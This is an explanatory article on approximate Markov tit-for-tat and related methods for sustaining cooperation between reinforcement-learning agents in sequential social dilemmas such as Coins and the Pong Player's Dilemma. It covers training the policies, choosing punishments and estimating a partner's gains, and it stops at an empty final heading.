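# Sustaining cooperation in sequential social dilemmas by switching between cooperative and defecting policies

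## Cooperation when defection is a course of behaviour

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each can gain by not cooperating. Pollution and arms races are examples. Game theorists have mostly studied such situations through games with two moves, "cooperate" and "defect", but real situations seldom offer such a simple choice. A driver who lets others merge and a driver who cuts in both steer, brake and accelerate, so an observer has to watch for a while to tell them apart. A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma of this kind, played out over many states and moves, in which cooperation and defection are policies, or rules of behaviour, rather than single actions.

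In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guard against exploitation by playing tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Defection in a sequential social dilemma is a course of behaviour, so there is no labelled move to copy. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) adapted tit-for-tat to this setting and called the result approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). An amTFT agent learns a cooperative and a defecting policy in advance, then switches between them according to how much its partner appears to gain by defecting.

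### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players choose at the same time between cooperating and defecting, with these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, since 5 and 0 average only 2.5. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these scores in the early 1980s, and they remain in use. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) give their learning agents 3 each for mutual cooperation,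 and 5 and 0 when one defects.

Repetition changes the incentives, because defecting in one round can reduce the defector's rewards in later rounds. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one round away counts for δ times its value, a reward two rounds away for δ², and so on. δ can represent impatience or the probability that the game continues for another round; the mathematics is nearly the same. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in it, would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and by the same reasoning would defect from the start.

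Three simple strategies for the repeated game recur throughout the literature. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies its partner's previous move. A player using Grim Trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, and then defects forever. Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, has the player repeat its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and change it after a payoff of 1 or 0. All three begin with cooperation, and all three need only the last round to pick the next move:

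| Last round (own move, partner's move) | Tit-for-tat | Grim Trigger | Pavlov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperate, defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Defect, cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Defect, defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

These strategies differ in how strongly they deter defection. Against Grim Trigger, a defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, while a cooperator gets 3 every round, so defection brings no gain if δ is at least 1/2. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once and then restore cooperation by cooperating through the retaliation. This yields 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so deterring it requires a δ of at least 2/3. Pavlov deters defection less than either, because a player who always defects against it alternates between 5 and 1. That averages the same 3 as cooperation and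 is slightly better if the player discounts the future at all. One round of punishment is too short at these payoffs, and the question of how long to punish also arises for amTFT.

Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated game and played them all against one another. Tit-for-tat won both this tournament and a second one, whose 63 entrants had seen the results of the first. He attributed its success to four properties: it is nice (never the first to defect), provokable (it retaliates), forgiving (it returns to cooperation when the partner does) and simple enough for a partner to understand. Grim Trigger has all of these except forgiveness.

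The evidence for the four properties is weaker than their fame suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), tit-for-tat finished fourteenth of fifty in the later tournament that most closely replicated Axelrod's, and neither of the top two strategies was simple. Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they begin alternating retaliation, and over a long game with occasional slips their average payoff falls to 2.25, the same as if they chose by tossing coins. Two Pavlov players recover from the same slip after one round of mutual defection. This helps explain why Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, found that Pavlov succeeded in evolutionary simulations with populations of imperfect strategies, though it does poorly where unconditional defectors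 are common. Axelrod's list is best treated as a set of sensible design goals. Lerer and Peysakhovich use it this way, saying that an agent "solves" a social dilemma if it has these properties.

The folk theorem is a more general result about repeated games. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only its own. A player's secure payoff is the most it can get when the other player tries to keep its payoff as low as possible; in the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1. Under the theorem, if the players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its secure payoff is the outcome of some equilibrium of the repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved versions for players who discount the future.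 With two players, the punishments that sustain the equilibrium need last only a limited time. Mutual cooperation at 3 each meets the theorem's conditions, but so does an average of 1.1 each, so the theorem shows that cooperation can last but gives no reason to expect it.

### From single moves to policies

A Markov game is the standard model for players who act in a changing environment. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function Rᵢ for each player i. Both functions depend only on the current state s and on the actions a₁ and a₂ that the players take in it. A policy πᵢ gives the probability that player i takes each action in each state. Once both players have a policy, one can ask what the game is worth to either of them from state s onwards. The answer is the value function, the expected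 sum of discounted rewards:

Vᵢ(s, π₁, π₂) = E[ rᵢ(0) + δ·rᵢ(1) + δ²·rᵢ(2) + … ]

where rᵢ(t) is player i's reward t turns from now. The Q function, Qᵢ(s, a, π₁, π₂), differs in one respect. Player i first takes the action a, whatever its policy prescribes, and both players follow the stated policies afterwards. Q therefore puts a price on a single action. Take the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.9 and two players who always cooperate. The value to each is 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. The Q function for defecting once, with cooperation on both sides ever after, is 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. The deviation is worth 2.

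Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used this machinery to define the sequential social dilemma. Their definition has three ingredients: a Markov game, in which each player may see only part of the state, a set Π^C of policies that count as cooperation, and a separate set Π^D of policies that count as defection. Take one policy from each set, let the players meet in all four combinations from some state, and record the values. Write V(C, D) for the value to a player who follows the cooperative policy while its partner follows the defecting one, and likewise for the rest. The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which:

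1. V(C, C) > V(D, D), so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. V(C, C) > V(C, D), so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
3. 2V(C, C) > V(D, C) + V(C, D), so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploitation;
4. V(D, C) > V(C, C), which they call greed, or V(D, D) > V(C, D), which they call fear, or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs satisfy all of these, with both greed and fear.

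Someone must still decide which policies count as cooperative and which as defecting, and cooperativeness usually comes in degrees. Leibo and colleagues choose a measurable behaviour and set cut-offs on it, which leaves some policies in neither set. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the rival for a time but earn no direct reward, so the only motive for firing is to have the apples to oneself. Frequent firing counts as defection. The researchers trained peaceful policies where apples were plentiful and aggressive ones where they were scarce, matched them against each other, and found that the payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

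So did the payoffs in Wolfpack, a game in which two agents hunt prey and earn more by capturing it together. But DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* reports that agents with more capacity for complex strategies attacked each other more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. A payoff matrix shows what policies earn when paired, but not how hard they are to learn.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2017 definition almost unchanged, but lets payoffs differ between players so long as each player's own payoffs satisfy the inequalities. Lerer and Peysakhovich use a narrower definition. They call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the two players' total reward, and they call a game a social dilemma only if no cooperative pair is an equilibrium. Their method, amTFT, therefore addresses greed, the temptation to defect on a partner who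 cooperates. In one version of the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets only 3. This game is a dilemma under the 2017 definition because a player may defect for fear that the other will. The narrower definition excludes it because neither player gains by defecting on a cooperator.

### One long game with a stranger

The setting for amTFT also differs from the one in which game theorists proved the folk theorem, where players play one game after another and the threat of defection in the next game sustains cooperation in the current one. An amTFT agent can train in the environment for as long as its designer likes, but then it plays a single game of perhaps several hundred turns with an unknown partner. Any punishment has to begin in the middle of play, from whatever state the two have reached, and any reconciliation has to follow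 in the same game. The agent also cannot count on a partner that learns over many encounters, as is assumed in research on opponent shaping, where an agent tries to steer how its partner learns. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "context", the memory of how the partner has changed from one game to the next, from "history", the memory of what has happened within the current game, which is the kind that tit-for-tat and its relatives need.

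A policy as defined above can respond to past moves only if the state records them. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the state can be the last pair of moves, which makes all three strategies in the earlier table ordinary policies. In most environments, the state doesn't include past moves. Suppose the players collect coins on a board, each coin belongs to one of them, and the state consists of the positions of the players and of any coin still on the board. When my partner steps on a coin, it disappears, and the board looks the same whether the coin was my partner's or mine. A policy that sees only the board must therefore respond to theft and honest collection in the same way.

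Memory is necessary but not sufficient. If both players always defect, neither gains by changing its behaviour alone, however much it remembers, and agents that learn from their own reward can settle into mutual defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore build the memory into their agent, as a running total of the partner's gains, rather than leaving the agent to discover reciprocity by itself.

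### Two test games

The coin example is close to Coins, the simpler of the two games used to test amTFT. Two players move up, down, left or right on a 5×5 board. Whenever the board has no coin, one appears with probability 0.1 per turn, in a random place and in one of the two players' colours. A player who takes a coin of either colour gains 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In training, the game ends with a small probability each turn and lasts 500 turns on average.

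Taking one's own coin thus adds 1 to the joint total, and taking the other player's subtracts 1. The best joint policy is for each player to collect only its own colour. A selfish player counts only the reward of 1 it gets from any coin it takes. If both players take whichever coin is nearest, about half the coins go to the wrong player, and the gains and losses cancel out.

Coins is still a common test, and Lee and colleagues use it with the same payoffs on a 3×3 board. Khan and colleagues argue that it is inadequate for studying temporally extended interaction, because very simple strategies succeed at opponent shaping in it. This criticism does not apply directly to amTFT, which does no shaping. But defection in Coins is a single visible event, a player stepping on a coin of the wrong colour, so the game is an easy test of whether an agent can recognise defection as a course of behaviour.

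The Pong Player's Dilemma is more demanding for the agents. It is the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, with altered rewards: a player who scores a point gets 1 and the other player loses 2. Each point lowers the pair's total reward by 1, so they do best if nobody scores. The agents see only the pixels on the screen. A defector plays to win, and the point comes many frames after the stroke that made it likely, so there is no identifiable moment at which the defector takes something.

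### How amTFT proceeds

Before the game, the designer trains two policies by having copies of the agent play each other. Rewarding both copies with the players' total reward produces the cooperative policy π^C, and rewarding each with only its own reward produces the defecting policy π^D. The agent starts with π^C when it meets its partner. After every turn, it estimates how much more the partner gained from its action than it would have from the action π^C prescribes, and adds this to a running balance. The agent keeps cooperating until the balance passes a threshold. It then plays π^D for enough turns to make the partner lose more than it had gained, clears the balance and returns to π^C.

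The agent is nice, provokable and forgiving in Axelrod's sense, and simple enough to explain to a partner in a few sentences. Unlike tit-for-tat, it judges the partner by the value of an action rather than by whether the action matches a prescribed one, so a partner with a different but equally cooperative style should escape punishment. It also returns to cooperation when the punishment is over, whatever the partner did in the meantime, whereas a tit-for-tat player waits for the partner to cooperate first. In this respect amTFT resembles Pavlov, and like Pavlov it gives a partner that always defects a new chance to exploit it after every punishment.

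## Training the cooperative and the defecting policy

An amTFT agent learns both of its policies through self-play, in which copies of the agent play each other. The designer can train both with the same environment, network and learning algorithm, changing only the reward.

In the selfish run, which produces π^D, each copy receives its own payoff, Rᵢ, and treats the other player as part of the environment. In the cooperative run, which produces π^C, both copies receive R₁ + R₂ after every turn.

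### Whether the learning settles

Both copies in the cooperative run maximize the same reward, so they act as a single learner controlling both players, which Lerer and Peysakhovich call a "super-agent". This makes the game an ordinary single-agent problem, so the usual convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning apply.

Those guarantees assume a learner that chooses both players' actions and can see the state, and cooperative runs can fail in practice. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained policies for a repeated game in which players get a reward only if they make the same choice. One choice gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. Some runs that rewarded the sum still settled on 2 each, and the researchers discarded those policies. Two learners that adjust separately can get stuck there, possibly because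 the sum falls from 4 to 0 if only one of them changes its choice. A single learner choosing for both players could change both choices at once and raise the sum to 5.

Hidden information causes a different failure. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) used a game called Fishery, in which two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and do best jointly if each lets young fish swim across and mature. Algorithms that estimate the value of each state could not learn cooperative policies. The researchers suspect this is because an agent sees the same thing after eating a fish as after letting it go, although the two situations are worth very different amounts to the pair. A policy gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly according to the rewards that follow, did learn cooperative policies.

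The selfish run has no such guarantee even in principle, because each copy learns against another copy that keeps changing. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In other games it can oscillate or cycle. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that selfish training converges. If it does, the result is an equilibrium, up to the accuracy of the networks, but not necessarily a good one.

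### Why self-play rarely finds reciprocity

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested whether selfish learners with a memory would discover something like tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which could make the two training runs unnecessary. The learners saw the last pair of moves, started as if both players had just cooperated, and improved by policy gradient. The game stopped with probability 0.05 after each round, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The payoff for defecting on a cooperator was 0.5, 1.3, 1.5 or 1.9.

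Cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoff for defecting on a cooperator was 0.5. At that value the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The paper's text gives the condition as w < 0 and defines w as the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, which does not match the 0.5 in the figure. The two agree if w means how much that payoff exceeds the 1 earned from mutual cooperation, as it does in one of the researchers' proofs, since a payoff of 0.5 then gives w = −0.5.

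The learners' policies could express good alternatives to defection, such as tit-for-tat, Grim Trigger and Pavlov. Against Grim Trigger, a cooperator expects 20 points, while an immediate defector gets at most 1.9. Lerer and Peysakhovich attribute the failure to mutual defection having a larger basin of attraction, which means that more starting points lead to it. Reciprocating is worthwhile only if the partner already reciprocates. Early in training, the partner's moves hardly depend on the learner's, so defecting earns more, and as both learners shift towards defection, there is less cooperation to reward.

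This differs from evolutionary simulations in which reciprocity spreads from a few tit-for-tat players through a population of defectors. Each tit-for-tat player loses only one round to a defector and gains many rounds of cooperation when it meets another tit-for-tat player. Two learners training together have no such population. People, by contrast, do find cooperative strategies in laboratory games with similar payoffs.

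Later work supports the general finding but limits it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes the cooperative equilibria of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as "notoriously hard to converge to" for learners that maximise their own reward. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), however, shows that differences in learning rate within a population of gradient learners can determine whether the population ends in unconditional defection or in stable, nearly optimal cooperation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that a cooperation rate reflects the algorithm, the memory and the discount factor together, so failure with one combination does not imply that others will fail.

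Self-play can therefore find reciprocity, but whether it does may depend on settings unrelated to the game, which is the case for building reciprocity by hand. Selfish self-play is still useful for training the defecting policy π^D that amTFT needs, because a selfish learner without memory cannot sustain cooperation.

### What the two rewards produced

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 100 replicates under each reward for Coins, with 40,000 games per run, or roughly 20 million turns. The network received four 5×5 grids marking the players' positions and the position and colour of any coin. The discount factor was 0.98, so a reward 50 turns away kept a little over a third of its value. For the Pong Player's Dilemma, they trained 18 replicates over 38,000 games. The input was screen images reduced to 42×42 pixels, along with the difference between successive frames, which shows how the ball is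 moving. None of the networks had a memory of earlier play.

In Coins, agents trained selfishly learned to pick up every coin, while agents trained cooperatively learned to pick up only coins of their own colour. In Pong, the selfish agents tried to score, while the cooperative agents hit the ball gently back and forth.

Peysakhovich and Lerer repeated the procedure with 50 pairs of agents in Fishery and 10 copies of each type on a larger Coins board, and again obtained greedy and cooperative behaviour. They reused the same 18 pairs in their Pong experiments, so those experiments provide no independent evidence about training in Pong.

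### Cooperative policies must be interchangeable

An amTFT agent learns to cooperate with a copy of itself, then plays with a partner it didn't train with. Suppose training run A produces the cooperative pair (A₁, A₂) and run B produces (B₁, B₂). Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that the mixed pair (A₁, B₂) also achieves the highest total payoff. They also assume that every cooperative pair divides this total between the players in the same way.

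Coins meets both conditions. Agents may take different routes to a coin, but each leaves the other's coins alone. The first condition fails when two agents meet in a narrow corridor. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but an agent that learned to keep left in one training run collides with an agent that learned to keep right in another. The second condition fails when the players can share 10 points as either 5 and 5 or 8 and 2. To an agent that learned the even split, a partner that learned to take 8 appears to be stealing 3, although the two only disagree about what cooperation is.

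A designer can test whether policies are interchangeable by pairing ones from separate training runs. Stastny and colleagues call this cross-play and compare it with self-play, which pairs policies that trained together. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, their agents generally cooperated in cross-play too. In games with several reasonable ways to cooperate, agents did somewhat worse in cross-play than in self-play, even when they were trained for the same objective. A designer who chooses training settings by self-play alone would miss this problem and may pick policies that cooperate only with their own copies.

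### Choosing how to punish

The punishment must leave the partner worse off than cooperation would, so if the partner is player 2, V₂(s, π^D, π^D) must be lower than V₂(s, π^C, π^C). Lerer and Peysakhovich also require the pair (π^D, π^D) to be an equilibrium even when both players know that the punishment will end. If the agent plays π^D for k turns and then returns to π^C, doing the same must be a best response for the partner. They call this condition π^D-dominance. It limits how much the partner can earn during the punishment, and the agent needs to know that limit to decide how long to punish.

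The condition is sufficient but not necessary. When it fails, the designer can train another learner against an agent that plays π^D for k turns and then π^C, letting the learner see how many turns remain. The learner's policy is an estimate of the partner's best response, and the agent can use it in place of π^D when calculating the partner's losses.

Selfish play is the standard punishment. Its main advantage is credibility, because once both players are playing π^D, the punisher has no reason to stop early. But both players lose the benefits of cooperation. In Coins, each player's average income falls to about zero, from 1 for every two coins that appear. If the partner keeps cooperating, the punisher gains at its expense, so a partner punished by mistake cannot easily tell punishment from exploitation.

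In some settings the agent can instead stop dealing with the partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich give the example of trade, where each side can produce what it needs instead of exchanging. The punisher gives up its own gains from trade, but the threat is credible because nobody can trade alone. The threat is weak, however, against a partner that has other customers. A player can't withdraw like this in Coins, because even if it stops collecting, it still loses 2 whenever the other player takes one of its coins.

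The harshest option is a policy trained to minimise the partner's reward, which Stastny and colleagues used in their version of amTFT. In one of their games, the punisher waits beside coins that only it can collect, because leaving them there stops new ones from appearing. If both players punish perfectly, neither gets any reward. The earlier *Non-myopic learning in repeated stochastic games* (2014) also uses a punishment strategy that holds down the partner's payoff, and continues it until the partner is worse off than if it had not deviated.

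Such a punisher could often earn more by relenting, so the threat depends on commitment. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) analyses a leader that commits to a strategy and a follower that makes its best response. A threat that would harm both players can still work, because the follower obeys and the leader never has to carry it out. An amTFT agent is committed in the sense that it runs a fixed program, but a stranger may not know the program. The agent will also sometimes misjudge its partner and carry out the threat, harming both.

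Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a compromise in which the punisher chooses, from the behaviours that hurt the partner enough, the one that gives the punisher the highest score, assuming that the partner responds as well as it can. In an experiment with a simulated self-driving car, this policy discouraged human drivers from bullying the car.

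The original tests of amTFT reveal little about which punishment is best, because selfish and spiteful players behave almost identically in them. Coins has only one coin on the board at a time, so both kinds of player race for it. In Pong, both play to win. Selfish play needs no extra training or commitment, so it is the sensible default, and a spiteful policy is worthwhile mainly where selfish play doesn't hurt the partner enough. None of these punishments offers much protection against a partner that will accept losses to cause harm.

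### Signs of a badly trained pair

A designer can find most training faults before the agent meets a stranger by playing the policies against one another:

| Match-up | Result with sound policies | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| π^C with π^C, same run | The highest joint total known for the game | The cooperative run settled on an inferior outcome |
| π^C with π^C, different runs | About the same total, divided in the same way | The policies depend on conventions that strangers do not share |
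| π^D with π^C | The defector earns more than a cooperator would | π^D is incompetent, or the game offers no temptation |
| π^D with π^D | Each player earns clearly less than under mutual cooperation | The punishment does not hurt, however long it lasts |
| π^D with a new selfish learner | The learner earns no more than π^D would in its place | The partner can escape the punishment by playing differently |

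The fourth test can be misleading without the fifth. Suppose that selfish training in Coins fails and produces agents that wander about without collecting anything. Two of them earn nothing together, which looks like effective punishment, but a competent partner facing one of them can take every coin and earn twice what it gets from cooperation. Stastny and colleagues had failures of this kind with a different learning algorithm in a coin game, and discarded runs in which neither agent became competent at picking up coins. For the fifth test, the new learner should start as a copy of π^D, because a complete beginner gets few coins against a fast opponent and learns slowly.

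Two policies that work well separately may also fail when the agent switches between them, because each learns mainly from the states that its own style of play reaches. In Pong, for example, π^C may take over from π^D when the ball is moving at an angle that never occurs between two cooperative players. Starting some training games from positions reached by the other policy would reveal this problem and help correct it. Switching can also take time. Peysakhovich and Lerer imagine a game in which cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right. An agent that switches too often stays in the middle and earns nothing, so each policy has to run long enough to take effect.

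## Measuring what the partner gains by deviating

To decide when to switch between its two trained policies, an amTFT agent must measure how much its partner gains by deviating from π^C.

### The debit

Call the agent player 1 and its partner player 2. In state s, the partner takes the action a₂, where the cooperative policy would have chosen π^C₂(s). The debit for that turn is

D = Q₂(s, a₂, π^C, π^C) − Q₂(s, π^C₂(s), π^C, π^C)

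Both terms are the partner's expected returns, computed from its own rewards. The first is its return from taking a₂ if both players cooperate from the next turn on. The second is its return from the prescribed action, again followed by cooperation. The later policies are the same in both terms, so the difference comes from that one action. For the single defection in the earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma example, the debit is 32 − 30 = 2.

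The assumption of cooperation afterwards may look too generous to a partner that means to go on defecting. But each later defection brings a debit of its own, and the sum comes out right. Write V(s) for what the game is worth to the partner from state s if both players cooperate from there. Suppose a turn pays the partner rₜ and takes the game from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. As long as the agent keeps to π^C, the debit for that turn is on average rₜ + δV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). Discounting the debits of n turns and adding them gives

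D₀ + δD₁ + … + δⁿ⁻¹Dₙ₋₁ = (r₀ + δr₁ + … + δⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁) + δⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

because the values in between cancel. The right-hand side is what the partner collected, plus what cooperation is still worth to it, minus what cooperation was worth at the start. This is its net gain over the whole stretch. An amTFT agent adds the debits without discounting them, which makes little difference over a short stretch when δ is close to 1.

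The debit does not include the agent's loss from the deviation. If π^C maximises the total reward, no deviation can raise that total, so the agent's loss is at least as large as the debit. If π^C is imperfect, the debit can exceed the agent's loss. For example, a partner that has found a quicker way to collect its own coins receives positive debits even though it takes nothing from the agent.

### A theft and a different route

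Suppose that in Coins the agent owns the red coins and the partner the blue ones. A new coin takes 10 turns on average to appear, and its owner needs about 3 more to reach it. Half the coins are blue, so under mutual cooperation the partner earns about 1 point every 26 turns, or 0.04 per turn.

A red coin now lies next to the partner and three steps from the agent. The cooperative policy would leave it alone, but the partner takes it and gains 1 point. The partner also takes it two turns sooner than the agent would have, so the next coin appears sooner, which adds about 0.1 to the partner's gain. The debit is therefore about 1.1. The agent loses about 3 because it receives a penalty of 2 and misses the point it was about to collect.

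Later, a blue coin lies two columns to the right of the partner and two rows up. The cooperative policy calls for a step right, but the partner steps up. Either way, the partner takes the coin three moves later, so the debit is 0.

An agent that judged its partner by actions would count both moves as deviations. There are six shortest routes to that blue coin, and two cooperative policies from separate training runs will often choose different ones. A Grim Trigger agent that judged this way would defect for the rest of the game the first time its partner took a different but harmless step. Allowing a fixed number of mismatches does not solve the problem, because the partner can use them to steal coins. About four red coins appear every hundred turns, so a partner allowed ten mismatches in that time could steal them all.

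### Estimating the debit by simulation

In most games the agent has to estimate the two Q values. Lerer and Peysakhovich mainly use rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. After each turn, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the partner's action with the one π^C prescribes. If they match, the debit is 0 and no simulation is necessary.
2. If they differ, it makes B copies of the game in which the partner takes its actual action, and B copies in which the partner takes the prescribed one.
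3. It plays every copy forward for M turns, using π^C for both players.
4. It averages the partner's reward over each batch of copies and subtracts the second average from the first.

The number of simulated turns grows with both B and M. With illustrative values of B = 50 and M = 40, checking one deviating move requires (50 + 50) × 40 = 4,000 simulated turns. If the partner only prefers other routes and differs from π^C in 250 turns of a 500-turn game, the agent simulates a million turns to find that the partner is not defecting. Twenty such games would require as many turns as a whole training run for Coins. Running the copies in parallel saves time but does not reduce the total computation. Peysakhovich and Lerer list the computation that rollouts require as a drawback of amTFT.

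Even 4,000 turns give only a rough estimate. In Coins, the partner's reward over 40 cooperative turns typically varies by about 1 point from copy to copy, depending on where and when coins appear. The difference between two averages of 50 copies then has a standard error of about 0.2. A theft worth 1.1 stands out against this error, but each harmless deviation also adds a small random error to the balance. Over a hundred harmless deviations, these errors typically add up to about 2, more than the debit for a theft. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. Using the same random draws in both batches, so that the same coins appear at the same times, takes less computation. With the two equally short routes, the paired copies would then continue in the same way and the errors would cancel.

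This is harder when the rewards themselves depend on luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer altered the Pong Player's Dilemma so that a player who concedes a point loses 20 with probability 0.1, instead of always losing 2. The expected loss is the same, so the true debits are too, but they note that rollouts now require large batches. The loss from one conceded point has a standard deviation of 6, so the average over 50 conceded points is still typically off by 0.85.

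The simulations must also run long enough to include the action's consequences. In Pong, a hard stroke earns nothing until the ball gets past the other paddle, so a simulation that stops earlier gives an estimated debit of zero. Longer simulations include more rewards unrelated to the stroke, so they need more copies.

Rollouts also need a simulator that can start from the current state. Every debit, however the agent estimates it, depends on the partner's rewards. Stastny and colleagues' version of amTFT uses the partner's reward function during play as well as in training. They assume that both sides have the same, correct model of the environment, but doubt that this would hold between real parties, who may use different simulators and have reasons not to disclose their preferences honestly. For example, if a partner's designer can convince an amTFT agent that stolen coins are worth only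 0.5 to the partner, each theft adds about half as much to the balance.

### Learning the values instead

A neural network that has learned the Q function can return both values almost instantly, without a simulator. But the agent needs the small differences between these large values to be correct on average.

Errors in rollouts are random and partly cancel as the game goes on, but a network makes the same mistake whenever a similar position comes up, so its errors add up. With δ = 0.98, mutual cooperation in Coins is worth about 2 points to each player. If a network overrates one of the partner's habitual moves by 1% of this, or 0.02 points, the balance is 4 points too high after 200 such moves, which is equivalent to more than three thefts.

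The network also has no examples of the action the agent most needs to judge. Cooperative players in Coins never take each other's coins, so a network trained on their games can only extrapolate the value of doing so. Longer training on the same kind of play does not help, because a better cooperative policy leads to such thefts even less often.

To fix this, Lerer and Peysakhovich add a second stage of training with a mixture of cooperative, defecting and random play, so the network trains on deviations and the positions they lead to. The mixture should affect only which situations the network learns about. The network must still learn the value of an action followed by cooperation on both sides. If it instead learned what the partner earns when the mixed play continues, its estimate for a theft would include rewards from later thefts, and the agent would count those again when they happened.

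In Coins, amTFT worked with the learned Q function, but less efficiently than with rollouts. Coins is a favourable case for learning Q because random play on a small board soon produces every kind of theft. In Pong, a random player seldom returns the ball, let alone hits a well-aimed winning shot, so most useful examples would have to come from the defecting policy. Rollouts are therefore safer where a fast simulator exists. The designer can also use them offline to check a learned Q function on deviations that matter.

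### Standards that follow the partner's habits

Later researchers have tried to do without both the simulator and the cooperative policy. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained what they call a niceness network alongside a selfish learner. It estimates how each of the partner's actions changes the agent's own future reward:

niceness = Q(s, a) − V(s)

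Here Q is the agent's expected reward after the partner takes action a in state s, and V is its expected reward before the partner's action is known. The network learns Q and V from the partner's states and actions and the agent's own rewards, so it doesn't need the partner's rewards. The agent then receives an extra reward for being as nice as its partner has been. It measures its own niceness by applying the same network to its own actions, so the method is limited to games where both players have the same options and payoffs.

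Measuring harm to the agent has a clear advantage over measuring gain to the partner because it detects a partner that destroys the agent's reward without benefiting itself. Such a partner scores badly on niceness but never accumulates a debit in amTFT. The disadvantage is that accidental harm from a clumsy partner also counts as hostility.

Over 100 games of Coins, the network's average score was −0.35 when the partner took the agent's coin, and close to 0 when it took its own coin or none. The scores therefore separated harmful from harmless collection, but −0.35 is small given that the agent immediately loses 2 points when the partner takes its coin. The baseline probably accounts for much of the difference. V reflects how the partner usually behaves, so when a partner that often takes the agent's coins comes close to one, the agent's expected reward has already fallen, and taking the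 coin changes it little. In one example from Eccles and colleagues, the network already gave low scores to moves that brought the partner nearer to the agent's coin. Rollouts in amTFT would give such a move a debit near 0, because the simulated partner cooperates from the next turn and leaves the coin alone.

A baseline based on the partner's usual behaviour can make a steady defector look neutral. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes a related effect in agents called Reciprocators. A Reciprocator compares the expected reward after the partner's action with the average over all the actions the partner might have taken, weighted by how often the partner takes each one. When a Reciprocator played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a selfish learner, the two at first came to cooperate. The learner's moves then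 became predictable, so its measured influence shrank towards zero, and the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The exploitation changed the learner's behaviour, which made its influence measurable again, and the rate of cooperation kept rising and falling.

A partner could shift the baseline by changing its behaviour, so Zhou and colleagues update it only every few games and train it on data from many earlier ones. This slows the drift but does not remove it. In amTFT, the baseline is π^C, which stays fixed during play, so the hundredth theft adds the same debit as the first.

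The niceness network also has too little data in places, and Eccles and colleagues found its estimates uninformative for actions the partner rarely takes. This was a problem when the agent applied the network to its own behaviour, so they penalised the agent for taking such actions. An amTFT agent cannot use this fix, because the unfamiliar actions it must judge are taken by an unknown partner.

The niceness agents cooperated more than selfish ones in Coins but did not reach the nearly perfect cooperation of amTFT. Eccles and colleagues gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They attribute the gap to amTFT's clear switches between two policies, which make the consequences of defecting easier for a partner to learn. The result is therefore weak evidence about which method measures deviations more accurately.

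### When the debit is negative

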